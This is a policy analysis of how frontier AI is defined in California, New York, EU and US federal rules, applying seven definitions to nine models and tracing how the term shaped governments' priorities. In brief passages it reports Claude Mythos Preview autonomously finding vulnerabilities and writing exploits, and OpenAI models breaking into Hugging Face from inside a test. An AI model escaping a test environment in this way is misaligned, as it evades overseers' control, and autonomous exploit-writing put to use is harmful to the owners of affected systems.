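*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* advised legislators to provide ways to update the numbers in a definition and to replace the measure itself. The early version of S.B. 53 would have done this by letting the Attorney General redefine "large developer" through regulation from 2027, using capabilities or financial resources as well as compute. Adding poorly resourced companies, or ones well behind the frontier, would still have required a new law.

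Legislators removed the power in September 2025. A reasonable argument for removing it was that the Attorney General also enforces the law and would have been choosing whom to prosecute under it, but legislators could have given the power to another agency, as S.B. 1047 did. Instead, the California Department of Technology will review the definitions every year and send recommendations to the legislature. It must consider definitions used elsewhere and align its recommendations with any federal definition, as far as the purposes of California's law allow.

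| Law | Who can change the definition | What they can change | Use so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| S.B. 1047 (vetoed) | A state agency, from 2027 | Compute thresholds, but not dollar amounts | Never took effect |
| California S.B. 53 | The legislature, on the Department of Technology's advice | Anything | First advice due by 1 January 2027 |
| New York RAISE Act | The legislature, on advice from a new state office | Anything | First report due from 2028 |
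| EU AI Act, general threshold | The European Commission, by delegated act | The threshold, benchmarks and indicators | Threshold unchanged as of 27 July 2026 |
| EU AI Act, single models | The European Commission, by designation | The status of one model | No designation publicly known |

New York's new office in the Department of Financial Services can write rules to implement the law and may add requirements to report or publish information. Davis Wright Tremaine describes this rulemaking authority as broad, which is accurate for reporting. But the law does not expressly let the office change the definitions, and an agency cannot normally replace a number that legislators wrote into a statute. The office could probably clarify vague terms, such as what it means to design a model for "generality of output".

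The European Commission has much broader powers to change the line. It can amend specified parts of an EU law through a delegated act, which takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member states' governments object within a set period. It can also designate a single general-purpose model as a systemic risk, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. The criteria, which the California committee summarises in its July analysis, include the model's size, training data, estimated cost, energy use, benchmark results and market reach, for which 10,000 registered business users is one indicator.

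Designation is the only power in the table that could cover a small, dangerous model without changing the threshold for everyone else, though the Commission has to notice the model first. It resembles the American directive that named two of Anthropic's models in June 2026, but the Commission must apply published criteria and the provider can later ask for a reassessment.

The Californian route is slow. If the Department of Technology recommends a change at the start of 2027 and legislators pass it that autumn, it would normally take effect in January 2028. By then, at the historical growth rate, the largest training runs would use about four times as much compute as when the department wrote its advice. A formal power to change the threshold does not guarantee speed either, as the Commission has left its threshold unchanged despite the pressure from France and Germany.

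A statute could reduce this dependence on political will by making the threshold change by default. For example, it could rise or fall by a published formula each January unless the regulator gave reasons for leaving it unchanged. The regulator would still need a power to designate individual models, because a formula based on compute would not identify a small model with an unexpected skill.

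## Nine models under each definition

On 1 July 2026, a model could meet some definitions of frontier AI but not others, and for some models nobody outside the company could tell whether they qualified. The table applies seven tests to nine models as of that date. Scores are from Epoch AI's index, where Claude Fable 5 had the highest score, 162.48, and GLM-5.2 led the open-weight models. Under the Frontier Model Forum's 12-month rule, a model had to beat o3-pro's score of 147.51. AlphaFold 3, released in 2024, predicts the structures that proteins form with DNA, drugs and other molecules.

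"Unknown" means that public information does not settle the question. The EU column covers only the presumption based on compute, and the California column covers the model, not its developer.

| Model | Forum, 2023 | Forum, current | Bletchley, fixed "today" | Bletchley, moving "today" | EU, 10²⁵ | California S.B. 53 | Order 14409 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | Out: below the best | Out: below o3-pro | In: better than GPT-4 | Out: below the best | In: over 10²⁶ (estimate) | In: over 10²⁶ (estimate) | Unknown: secret threshold |
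| Grok 4 | Out: below the best | Unknown: benchmarks not named | In: better than GPT-4 | Out: below the best | In: over 10²⁶ (estimate) | In: over 10²⁶ (estimate) | Unknown: secret threshold |
| GPT-5 | Out: 12 points below the best | In: scores 150.00 | In: better than GPT-4 | Out: 12 points below the best | Unknown: compute unpublished | Unknown: compute unpublished | Unknown: secret threshold |
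| Claude Mythos Preview | Unknown: no comparable score | In: far above o3-pro | In: better than GPT-4 | Unknown: no comparable score | Unknown: compute unpublished | Unknown: compute unpublished | Unknown: secret threshold |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Out: below the best | Out: below o3-pro | In: matches GPT-4, by Meta's account | Out: below the best | In: 3.8 × 10²⁵ | Out: 38% of the threshold | Unknown: secret threshold |
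| DeepSeek-V3 | Out: below the best | Out: below o3-pro | In: better than GPT-4 | Out: below the best | Out: 33% of the threshold | Out: 3% of the threshold | Unknown: secret threshold |
| GLM-5.2 | Out: 10 points below the best | In: scores 152.02 | In: better than GPT-4 | Out: 10 points below the best | Unknown: compute not established | Unknown: compute not established | Unknown: secret threshold |
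| Evo 2 | Out: narrow | Out: narrow | Unknown: harm disputed | Unknown: harm disputed | Out: 22% of the threshold | Out: 2% of the threshold | Out: no cyber skills |
| AlphaFold 3 | Out: narrow | Out: narrow | Unknown: harm disputed | Unknown: harm disputed | Out: narrow | Out: narrow | Out: no cyber skills |

### Why the answers differ

Llama 3.1 405B is a large model that is no longer advanced. Meta published the model's training compute, so the EU's presumption clearly applies. Meta could use benchmark results to contest that presumption and, two years after the model's release, would have a strong argument. The model does not meet the Forum's current rule because it scores below o3-pro. It is also below California's threshold, which is 2.6 times the compute that Meta used.

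By Epoch's estimate, OpenAI's GPT-4.5 is over California's threshold, but it fails the Forum's current rule. GPT-5 passes that rule, but OpenAI has not published its training compute. A regulator working from public estimates could therefore be confident that California's threshold covers GPT-4.5 but unsure whether it covers GPT-5, the stronger model. GPT-5 probably exceeds the EU's lower threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, since Epoch estimates that GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP and it would be surprising if OpenAI had trained GPT-5 with less than half of that.

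Claude Mythos Preview also lacks a comparable benchmark score. Anthropic calculated a score of 161, using a different selection of benchmarks from Epoch's. That is more than 13 points above o3-pro, enough to put the model in the Forum's current class even if the two scales differ by several points. It is only 1.5 points below Claude Fable 5, which is too close to tell whether Mythos Preview matched or exceeded the best model at the time.

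Mythos Preview is also the most likely of the nine to meet the cyber test in Executive Order 14409. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a graded comparison of nine AI companies, reports that Mythos found thousands of previously unknown vulnerabilities in major operating systems and browsers and wrote working attacks for them without human guidance, in some cases for under $50 a run. According to CSIS, the model's restricted release in April prompted the White House to consider the review process that became the order. A threshold that excluded Mythos Preview would be hard to explain, but outsiders cannot check the threshold. It may not even have existed on 1 July, since officials had until 1 August to define a covered frontier model, according to Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*.

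DeepSeek-V3 qualifies under only one of the seven tests, the Bletchley definition with "today" fixed in November 2023. GLM-5.2, another Chinese open-weight model, also passes the Forum's current rule because it is newer and stronger. None of the seven tests depends on whether a model's weights are open.

A bill pending in Michigan, H.B. 4668, might treat DeepSeek-V3 differently. According to CSIS, it would cover a developer that had spent over $5 million on computation for a model and over $100 million on computation for all its models in the previous 12 months. CSIS thinks the drafters had DeepSeek-R1 in mind, the reasoning model that DeepSeek built on V3. DeepSeek put the cost of training V3 at about $5.6 million, just over the $5 million threshold. Outsiders can only estimate whether the company's total spending passed $100 million.

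Only the Bletchley Declaration could cover AlphaFold 3 or Evo 2. On the more natural reading of its sentence, a narrow model doesn't have to be compared with other models, so it doesn't matter whether "today" is a fixed date or a moving one. Somebody has to judge whether the model is "relevant" and could cause harm, which neither a benchmark score nor a compute figure would settle. The case is stronger for Evo 2, which writes new DNA sequences. AlphaFold 3 predicts the structure of molecules that a user already has in mind, which could help someone check a candidate toxin, but drug designers want the same predictions.

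Of the 63 answers in the table, 20 are unknown, 15 of them because information is missing. Seven of those 15 depend on the government's secret threshold, six on compute, and two on a comparable score for Mythos Preview. Disclosing this information would settle all 15 without changing any definition.

The other five are due to wording. Four concern the Declaration's undefined harm condition, and the fifth is Grok 4 under the Forum's current rule. xAI released Grok 4 a month after o3-pro and claimed the lead on several benchmarks, but the Forum does not specify which benchmarks count. Wording also explains the disagreements over Llama 3.1 405B and DeepSeek-V3. Both companies published enough to calculate compute, so more data would not resolve these disagreements, which arise because some definitions are relative and others are absolute.

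### Who acts as if California's law applies

CSIS infers from Epoch's estimates that S.B. 53 would in practice cover only three models: xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4, and OpenAI's GPT-4.5. The law's main duties began on 1 January 2026, according to National Law Review's *California's SB 53* (2026), not in January 2027, the starting date CSIS gives.

The United States Studies Centre, an Australian research institute, also gives a figure of three models. The American think tank Brookings describes the threshold as "several orders of magnitude" above current training runs, so that no existing model meets it, but also estimates that the law covers five to eight companies, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. These statements cannot both be right, because high revenue alone does not bring a company under the law, as the law firm Mayer Brown (2025) explains. The threshold also cannot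 be several orders of magnitude above current training runs, because Llama 3.1 405B had reached 38% of it in 2024.

The companies' own documents offer a check on these estimates.

| Developer | Evidence on California's law | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Framework written for the law, 28 May 2026 | Signed |
| xAI | Framework that claims compliance, December 2025 | Signed the safety chapter only |
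| Anthropic | Compliance framework, published before the law took effect | Signed |
| Google | Updated its safety framework; link to the law unclear | Signed |
| Meta | Updated its safety framework; link to the law unclear | Declined |
| DeepSeek | No published framework | Not listed |
| Z.ai | No published framework | Not listed |

So at least three developers treat themselves as covered, including one that CSIS's inference omits. Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework shortly before S.B. 53 took effect and named it as its compliance document for the law. The framework covers cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, sabotage by AI and loss of control. Anthropic kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a separate, voluntary document, much as OpenAI later did with its Preparedness Framework.

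xAI (2025) states outright that its framework complies with the Californian law, and quotes the statute's definition of catastrophic risk. The framework allows a release if the model answers fewer than one in 20 restricted questions on biology and chemistry, and if it is dishonest in fewer than half the cases on MASK, a test of whether a model lies under pressure. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) then reports tests made under the framework in April, including tests of the model's knowledge of weapons and its hacking skills.

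OpenAI's document came in May, nearly five months after the law took effect. OpenAI already had the Preparedness Framework and may have relied on it until then, so the delay does not show that the company thought itself exempt.

The evidence for Google and Meta is weaker. The Future of Life Institute, which collected evidence up to 3 June 2026, reports that both published or updated fuller frameworks as American and European deadlines approached. The timing suggests a legal motive but doesn't prove one. Companies had published such frameworks voluntarily for years, and METR's list includes Naver of South Korea and G42 of the United Arab Emirates.

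Searching for reports that name the law also won't identify the companies it covers. California's law lets developers include the required information in a larger document, such as a system card or model card. Most leading developers already publish these for new models, and a card doesn't have to say which law it satisfies.

### Why the estimate and the conduct differ

The main reason is probably missing data. Epoch's list leaves out models whose compute outsiders cannot estimate, so CSIS is wrong to treat a model's absence from the list as evidence that it is below the threshold.

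The law's total also includes computation used for later modifications, as Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) notes. Outsiders can sometimes estimate the computation used in the original training run from a model's size and data, but they rarely know how much was used afterwards. A large training run can also bring a company under the law months before Epoch has a model to list.

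CSIS's estimate could still be right, because a company may publish a compliance framework without having passed 10²⁶ operations. It may expect to pass the threshold soon, want one document for several laws, or prefer to do more than the law requires. Anthropic also had a reason to be seen complying, since it had endorsed S.B. 53 and was asking Congress for a similar federal law. Its framework shows that it treats itself as covered, but not how much compute any of its models used.

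For the same reason, a company's conduct is not enough to fill in the unknown cells of the first table. A single training run is enough to make Anthropic a frontier developer, and that run may not be the one that produced Mythos Preview. xAI's December framework applies to its "AI models, such as Grok", with no compute minimum, so the tests on Grok 4.20 do not prove that the model passed the threshold.

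CSIS's figure is best read as a minimum number of developers covered. To get a real count, California would need each company to state which of its models exceed 10²⁶ operations. Companies wouldn't need to disclose the exact number of operations for each model, which would reveal much more to competitors.

### Signatures and notifications in the EU

The EU requires that kind of declaration, but providers notify the European Commission of systemic-risk models through a platform designed to keep the notices confidential. The Commission says, without naming any providers, that its AI Office has been receiving information from them since August 2025 and that "most of the relevant providers" have signed the code of practice. Outsiders therefore cannot tell which providers have notified the Commission, or about which models.

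The European Commission's page for *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 28 signatories in April 2026 and 21 in September. Eight companies, most of them little known, had left the list and one had joined. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI were on both lists, so they were almost certainly signatories on 1 July. xAI had signed only the safety chapter, which is written for systemic-risk models.

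Signing the safety chapter is poor evidence that a company has a systemic-risk model, because the European Commission allows providers to sign it even if they neither have such a model nor plan to build one. The September list also has more companies than are likely to be covered. *An Introduction to the Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*, published by artificialintelligenceact.eu, puts that number at 5 to 15 worldwide.

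A missing signature is equally weak evidence that a company is exempt. *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that Meta declined to sign, yet Llama 3.1 405B is the only one of the nine models whose developer has published a total above 10²⁵ FLOP. Meta has to show compliance in another way. The same would be true of Z.ai if GLM-5.2 crossed the threshold, because, according to the Commission, the Act applies to any provider that places a model on the EU market, wherever the company is established.

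Providers also faced less pressure on 1 July than a month later. The Act's duties had applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand information or access to a model, impose fines of up to 3% of global turnover and have a model withdrawn from the market.

The Act also requires the Commission to publish and update a list of systemic-risk models, while protecting trade secrets. No such list appears to be public yet. It would show whether GPT-5, Mythos Preview and GLM-5.2 belong to the EU's class without their developers having to reveal compute figures.

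## How the choice of term changed what governments examined

A definition of frontier AI identifies a set of models but doesn't specify what to check them for. A government examining a chatbot can test whether it would help someone make a weapon, or whether it ranks job applicants unfairly. Critics say that the word "frontier" steered governments towards the first kind of test. Official documents show fairly clearly what governments examined but seldom why, so any assessment of this claim depends mostly on comparing texts and the order of events.

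### The summit's choice of risks

In its introduction to the Bletchley summit, the UK government named two categories of risk as the focus: misuse, such as a model helping with a biological or cyber attack, and loss of control over advanced systems. It left misinformation, bias, discrimination and mass automation to national policy and to existing international work, including that of the OECD, the Council of Europe and the G7. It wrote that it did not mean to minimise these harms, only to avoid duplicating other efforts.

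That division of labour was reasonable for countries that took part in the other efforts. But CSIS's *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1* lists nine countries at Bletchley that did not belong to the G7, the OECD or the Global Partnership on AI, among them China, Indonesia, Kenya and Nigeria. These countries could raise bias or job losses at the United Nations, but not in those three forums.

The introduction gives the critics some support. The government justified its two categories on the grounds that a small set of harms was most likely to arise at the frontier. Starting from the frontier tends to leave out harms that older and simpler systems also cause, such as discrimination. However, the government also wrote that it had selected types of AI system according to the risks they might pose. If so, it was already worried about weapons and loss of control, and chose a term that fit those worries.

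The government could have focused the summit on biased answers and false news stories without changing the definition of frontier AI, because the most advanced chatbots of 2023 could produce both. However, the definition excluded most software for screening job applicants, recognising faces or predicting crime, because that software is not general-purpose.

The discussions were also broader than the introduction suggests. Four of the first day's eight roundtables were about risks, and one of those four dealt with crime, elections and global inequality. According to the UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023), a set of notes agreed with the chairs, that group concluded that existing frontier AI posed "an existential threat to democracy, human rights, civil rights, fairness, and equality". The roundtable on loss of control, however, concluded that current models posed no existential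 risk and were relatively easy to control, though future ones might not be.

Participants at the Bletchley Park summit disagreed about which risks to prioritise. The UK government's *Chair’s Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) describes misuse, loss of control and sudden leaps in capability as particularly pressing, but adds that participants wanted governments to tackle current harms with the same urgency.

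### Objections to the agenda and the word

Two days before the summit, more than 100 civil society organisations sent Prime Minister Rishi Sunak an open letter. It was coordinated by Connected by Data, the digital-rights group Open Rights Group, and the TUC, which is the federation of British trade unions. Connected by Data's *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a “missed opportunity”* (2023) announced the letter on behalf of all three. In the passage that UNI Global Union reproduces, the signatories complained that the summit was closed to outsiders and gave too much attention to "remote" existential risks from "frontier" AI. They added that the corporations building those systems were now seeking to shape the rules.

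Computer Weekly quotes the harms that the letter's signatories wanted leaders to discuss instead: algorithms getting people fired, lenders profiling applicants unfairly by postcode, biometric surveillance, predictive policing, and small businesses and artists losing out to a handful of large companies. Most of the systems behind the first four are narrow ones that a bank, an employer or a police force buys, so adding bias tests for GPT-4 to the summit's programme would not have covered them.

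Other complaints concerned the guest list. According to CSIS, most of the civil society groups that travelled to London for the summit met separately at the British Library because they had not been invited. US Vice President Kamala Harris made a version of their argument in a speech at the American embassy on the summit's first day. If an elderly man lost his healthcare plan because of a faulty algorithm, she asked, "is that not existential for him?"

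Jack Stilgoe, a supporter of responsible AI who took part in the summit, thought the government had let the AI industry set the agenda. Brigitte Nerlich quotes him in a University of Nottingham blog post from that October, which traces the term's origin. Industry did contribute to the definition. The government said its definition built on those already used by companies and civil society, and the Frontier Model Forum's founders had published theirs three months earlier. But academic researchers were using the term too, as *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* shows, so the government's use of the companies' term is weak evidence that they set the agenda.

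*The harms of terminology* (Helfrich, 2024) argues for rejecting the term because its imagery is colonial and it draws attention away from the harms AI causes now. *How the “Frontier” Became the Slogan of Uncontrolled AI* (Schneier on Security, 2024) makes a similar case from American history, where the idea of open land ready for the taking helped excuse imperialism and exploitation. It also dates the phrase "frontier AI" to 2018 or earlier, well before any government adopted it.

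Official language partly reflects the frontier imagery. The glossary in the UK's introduction describes frontier AI as being at the cutting edge and "therefore offering the most opportunities", and mentions new risks second. None of the main official definitions takes into account the labour, water and creative work that critics see companies taking. AlgorithmWatch, a group that studies automated decisions, objected to the summit's focus on hypothetical futures and pointed to Kenyan workers who earned between $1.32 and $2 an hour labelling toxic material for ChatGPT. It also described a Google data centre in Quilicura, Chile, that could make droughts worse. Many authors and artists regard the use of their work in training as theft.

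Definitions of "frontier AI" don't mention labour or water, but neither do definitions that avoid the word "frontier", such as "dual-use foundation model" in President Biden's order and "covered model" in S.B. 1047. Showing that the metaphor itself influenced officials would require their testimony, or an experiment in which people set priorities after reading about either "frontier" or "general-purpose" AI.

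Roel Dobbe of Delft University of Technology objected instead to the word "model" in "frontier model". Writing for AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme on algorithms and public values, he argued that companies' safety methods concentrate on making a model's output more acceptable, whereas safety engineers have long known that more reliable software is not necessarily safer, because safety depends on the whole system in which people use it. His criticism fits the summit's outcome reasonably well. Companies and several governments agreed to test the next generation of models before release, but left testing for the risks of particular uses, such as critical infrastructure, as a topic for later meetings.

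*Frontier AI, Power, and the Public Interest*, by Leslie, Ashurst and colleagues, argues that talk of unforeseen capabilities and pre-release testing crowded out questions about who controls AI development and who benefits from it. The paper also contrasts the grand language of a historic turning point with the modest results, which were mostly voluntary commitments and non-binding codes. A government could answer the complaint about modest results by passing stricter rules for the same class of models, but addressing control and benefit would require it to examine companies and markets as well.

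### The case for a separate class

Defenders of the summit argued that the most capable models pose distinct problems. The Centre for Future Generations' *The Bletchley Declaration and the safety of frontier AI* calls frontier AI qualitatively different because developers grow it instead of building it. An engineer can trace why a bridge collapsed, but a developer who looks inside a neural network finds only tables of billions of numbers.

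Nobody writes out a neural network's reasoning line by line, which is a good reason to worry about neural networks but does not distinguish frontier AI, because it is also true of a small image classifier. The article uses a self-driving car as an example of dangerous frontier behaviour, and counts the image generators DALL·E 3 and Midjourney as frontier AI, although the UK discussion paper had classed DALL·E 3 as narrow.

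Unpredictability is a better reason to examine frontier models first. Sexton (2026), in *What Are Frontier AI Models?*, emphasises that the newest models can acquire abilities their developers did not foresee. Companies and regulators have years of experience with the faults of an old model but none with those of a new one, so it makes sense to examine the new one first. This argument supports prioritising frontier models temporarily. It does not imply that older systems are harmless, and Sexton also wants governments to manage the risks of non-frontier AI.

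Readers can judge more easily now than in 2023 whether those risks were merely speculative. In *Anticipatory AI Ethics*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Seth Lazar defends looking ahead, but only to futures that people can reasonably understand from present knowledge. Cyberattacks met that standard. By 2026, Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of unknown software flaws, and OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face from inside a test. The letter's word "remote" therefore looks wrong for cyber risks. Whether it is right for human extinction is still disputed, and AI's progress in hacking does not help people who are unfairly refused loans.

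Some people on both sides want governments to examine more than one set of concerns. *What term to use for AI in different policy contexts?*, a forum post comparing six common terms, finds "frontier AI" very helpful for discussing the most advanced models at a given moment, but warns against limiting AI governance to them. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, an AlgorithmWatch position paper, Müller and Spielkamp say they take both long-term and current risks seriously, but they want the debate to concentrate on who is accountable. However, staff time and ministers' attention are limited, and a two-day summit cannot cover everything.

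### Four names for one British institution

The UK has had a government team for testing advanced AI since 2023, under four names.

| Name | Period | Access to models | Risks it was set up or said to examine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foundation Model Taskforce | Until September 2023 | Large AI companies promised early access in June | Safety of foundation models |
| Frontier AI Taskforce | September to November 2023 | The same promises, with details still under negotiation | Misuse, societal harm, loss of human control, unpredictable progress |
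| AI Safety Institute | November 2023 to February 2025 | Companies at the summit agreed to testing before release | Everything from bias and misinformation to loss of control |
| AI Security Institute | Since February 2025 | Agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, as of February 2026 | Weapons, cyberattacks, and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse |

The first change of term narrowed the subject considerably on paper, because it excluded foundation models that were old, small or weak, but it probably changed little in practice. What the team could test depended largely on the access that companies had promised in June 2023, when it still had its original name. The UK Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Frontier AI Taskforce* (2023), a progress report from late October, credits those promises to the team under its later name, the "Frontier AI Taskforce".

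Noema's *The Politics Of Superintelligence* presents the taskforce as evidence that governments cared mainly about extreme, hypothetical dangers. The progress report only partly supports this. The taskforce had recruited Rumman Chowdhury, who specialises in evaluating social harms, and planned a ten-minute demonstration of societal harm at the summit, alongside three other areas of risk. But it described its partners' expertise as covering biosecurity, cybersecurity and deceptive behaviour. The appointment and the demonstration show that social harms were within the taskforce's remit, but not that they received an equal share of its work.

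The taskforce's research continued in the AI Safety Institute, so the next change of name mostly reflected that the body had become permanent. The new name dropped the word "frontier", but the institute kept testing the leading companies' models.

The third name change, in February 2025, had a greater effect on what the team examined. Technology secretary Peter Kyle said the new name reflected a focus on serious risks with security implications, and the government announced that the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. This was the narrowest official description of the team's work so far, and it came more than a year after the team had dropped "frontier" from its name. The list of harms changed, while the companies whose models the institute tested stayed much the same.

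Even then, the change was less complete than the announcement suggested, as the institute still published research on subjects that don't fit easily under weapons or hacking. In December 2025, one of its studies showed that training language models for persuasion could make them up to 51% more persuasive on political issues, and less accurate. The same month, the institute reported that nearly one in ten people in the UK used systems such as chatbots for emotional purposes every week.

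There is no complete public list of the models the team tested under each name, so a smaller change in its choice of models could have gone unnoticed. The models became newer and stronger as companies replaced them, which would have happened whatever the team was called.

In the King's Speech of July 2024, the new Labour government used a different phrase when it promised to seek legislation placing requirements on developers of "the most powerful artificial intelligence models". The phrase is relative, like "match or exceed", but it includes no measure of power or number of models, and it is not limited to general-purpose models. These gaps had no practical effect, because by September 2026 the government still had not introduced a bill.

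### The report that dropped "frontier"

Countries at the Bletchley summit supported a "State of the Science" report, which the chair's summary describes as covering the capabilities and risks of frontier AI. The UK government asked the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio to lead the writing, with an advisory panel representing the participating countries. The report became the International AI Safety Report, whose first full edition, published in January 2025, covered "general-purpose AI" instead.

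The term "general-purpose AI" covers many more models than "frontier AI" does when the latter is defined by comparison with the best models. On 1 July 2026, Llama 3.1 405B, GPT-5 and GLM-5.2 all trailed the leading model, so a study of models that "match or exceed" the best on that day would have excluded them. A study of general-purpose AI could cover all three. It could also follow a model throughout its life, including when it has the most users, which may be long after it has lost the lead.

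Many harms do not require the best model. A fraudster can imitate a relative's voice with an old system, and an employer can replace staff with a cheap one. Open-weight models, which usually trail the leaders by some months, can also spread harmful uses, and nobody can recall these models once they are released. A report confined to the frontier could cover these problems in the newest models but would miss most of the evidence about them.

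The 2025 edition used this wider scope. It covered biological and cyber attacks and loss of control, as the summit had, but also bias, fake content, privacy, copyright, job losses, environmental damage and the concentration of the market in a few companies. That list includes all three subjects the UK's introduction had left to other forums.

The wider term still did not cover narrow AI, such as a bank's credit-scoring program or a tool that predicts where crime will occur. A report on general-purpose AI would therefore leave out the main examples of many people who signed the 2023 letter. Evo 2 and AlphaFold 3 would also be outside its main subject, although the Bletchley Declaration's phrase about narrow AI could have included them.

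The same government started both the summit and the report within two days, but the difference in what they covered can't be attributed to the choice of term alone. A large international group with government advisers from many countries wrote the report, and it had more reasons to include job losses and market concentration than a British team planning a short meeting. A report of several hundred pages also has room for subjects that a summit does not.

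### Wording against events and politics

If the word "frontier" narrowed what governments looked for, texts that use it should list fewer dangers than texts that do not.

| Text | Name of the class | Main dangers |
|---|---|---|
| UK summit introduction, 2023 | Frontier AI | Misuse and loss of control |
| Executive Order 14110, 2023 | Dual-use foundation model | Weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, evading human control |
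| California S.B. 1047, 2024 (vetoed) | Covered model | Weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, serious crimes with little human control |
| EU AI Act and code of practice | General-purpose model with systemic risk | Similar dangers, plus large-scale manipulation and violations of rights |
| International AI Safety Report, 2025 | General-purpose AI | Similar dangers, plus bias, job losses, privacy and others |
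| California S.B. 53, 2025 | Frontier model | Weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, other crimes, loss of control |
| Executive Order 14409, 2026 | Covered frontier model | Cyber capabilities |

Biden's order came out days before the Bletchley summit and singled out almost the same dangers, though it used a different name for the class of models it covered. S.B. 1047 and S.B. 53 also list similar dangers, but only S.B. 53 calls the models it regulates "frontier" models. American officials could therefore arrive at the narrow list of dangers without using that name for the models.

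The two texts about general-purpose AI have the widest lists, as the critics would expect. But the EU was already writing a law about fundamental rights and product safety when it added general-purpose models, and the international report had a broad group of authors. Seven texts are too few to separate the effect of a term from the aims of the people who chose it.

The order of events in the United States suggests that elections and worries about overregulation changed policy before the new names appeared. CSIS describes safety as a leading concern for policymakers in 2023, followed by a turn towards investment, adoption and competition with China. The international meetings were called a "Safety" summit in 2023, an "Action" summit in Paris in 2025 and an "Impact" summit in India in 2026. The American AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

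Governments kept using the word "frontier" after this shift. California put it into law in September 2025, after legislators narrowed the bill's duties during negotiations, and New York followed. President Trump then used it in his June 2026 order. Because the term stayed in use while governments became more interested in safety, lost that interest and partly regained it, the term alone cannot explain those changes.

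Claude Mythos Preview is a clearer test because it appeared before the government had written the relevant definition. After the model's restricted release in April 2026, the White House began to consider government review of models before release, for the first time under that administration. Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, said officials were studying a possible executive order under which models with serious security implications would reach the public only after being "proven safe".

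Around the same time, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation agreed with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test their models before release. It already had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. The president's order followed in June, and officials had until August to set its threshold. The government therefore increased its scrutiny before it defined the models. The definition selects models by the same cyber skills that had made Mythos alarming.

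Politics still influenced the response. Hassett suggested that developers might have to prove their models were safe, but the final order provided only for voluntary access. The same model could have led to a licensing scheme under a government less opposed to regulation.

The wording matters more once officials have to apply it. The 2026 order concentrates on cyber capabilities because of Mythos Preview. If the next alarming model can design pathogens instead, the government will have to amend the order or rely on another power, as it did with export controls in June 2026.
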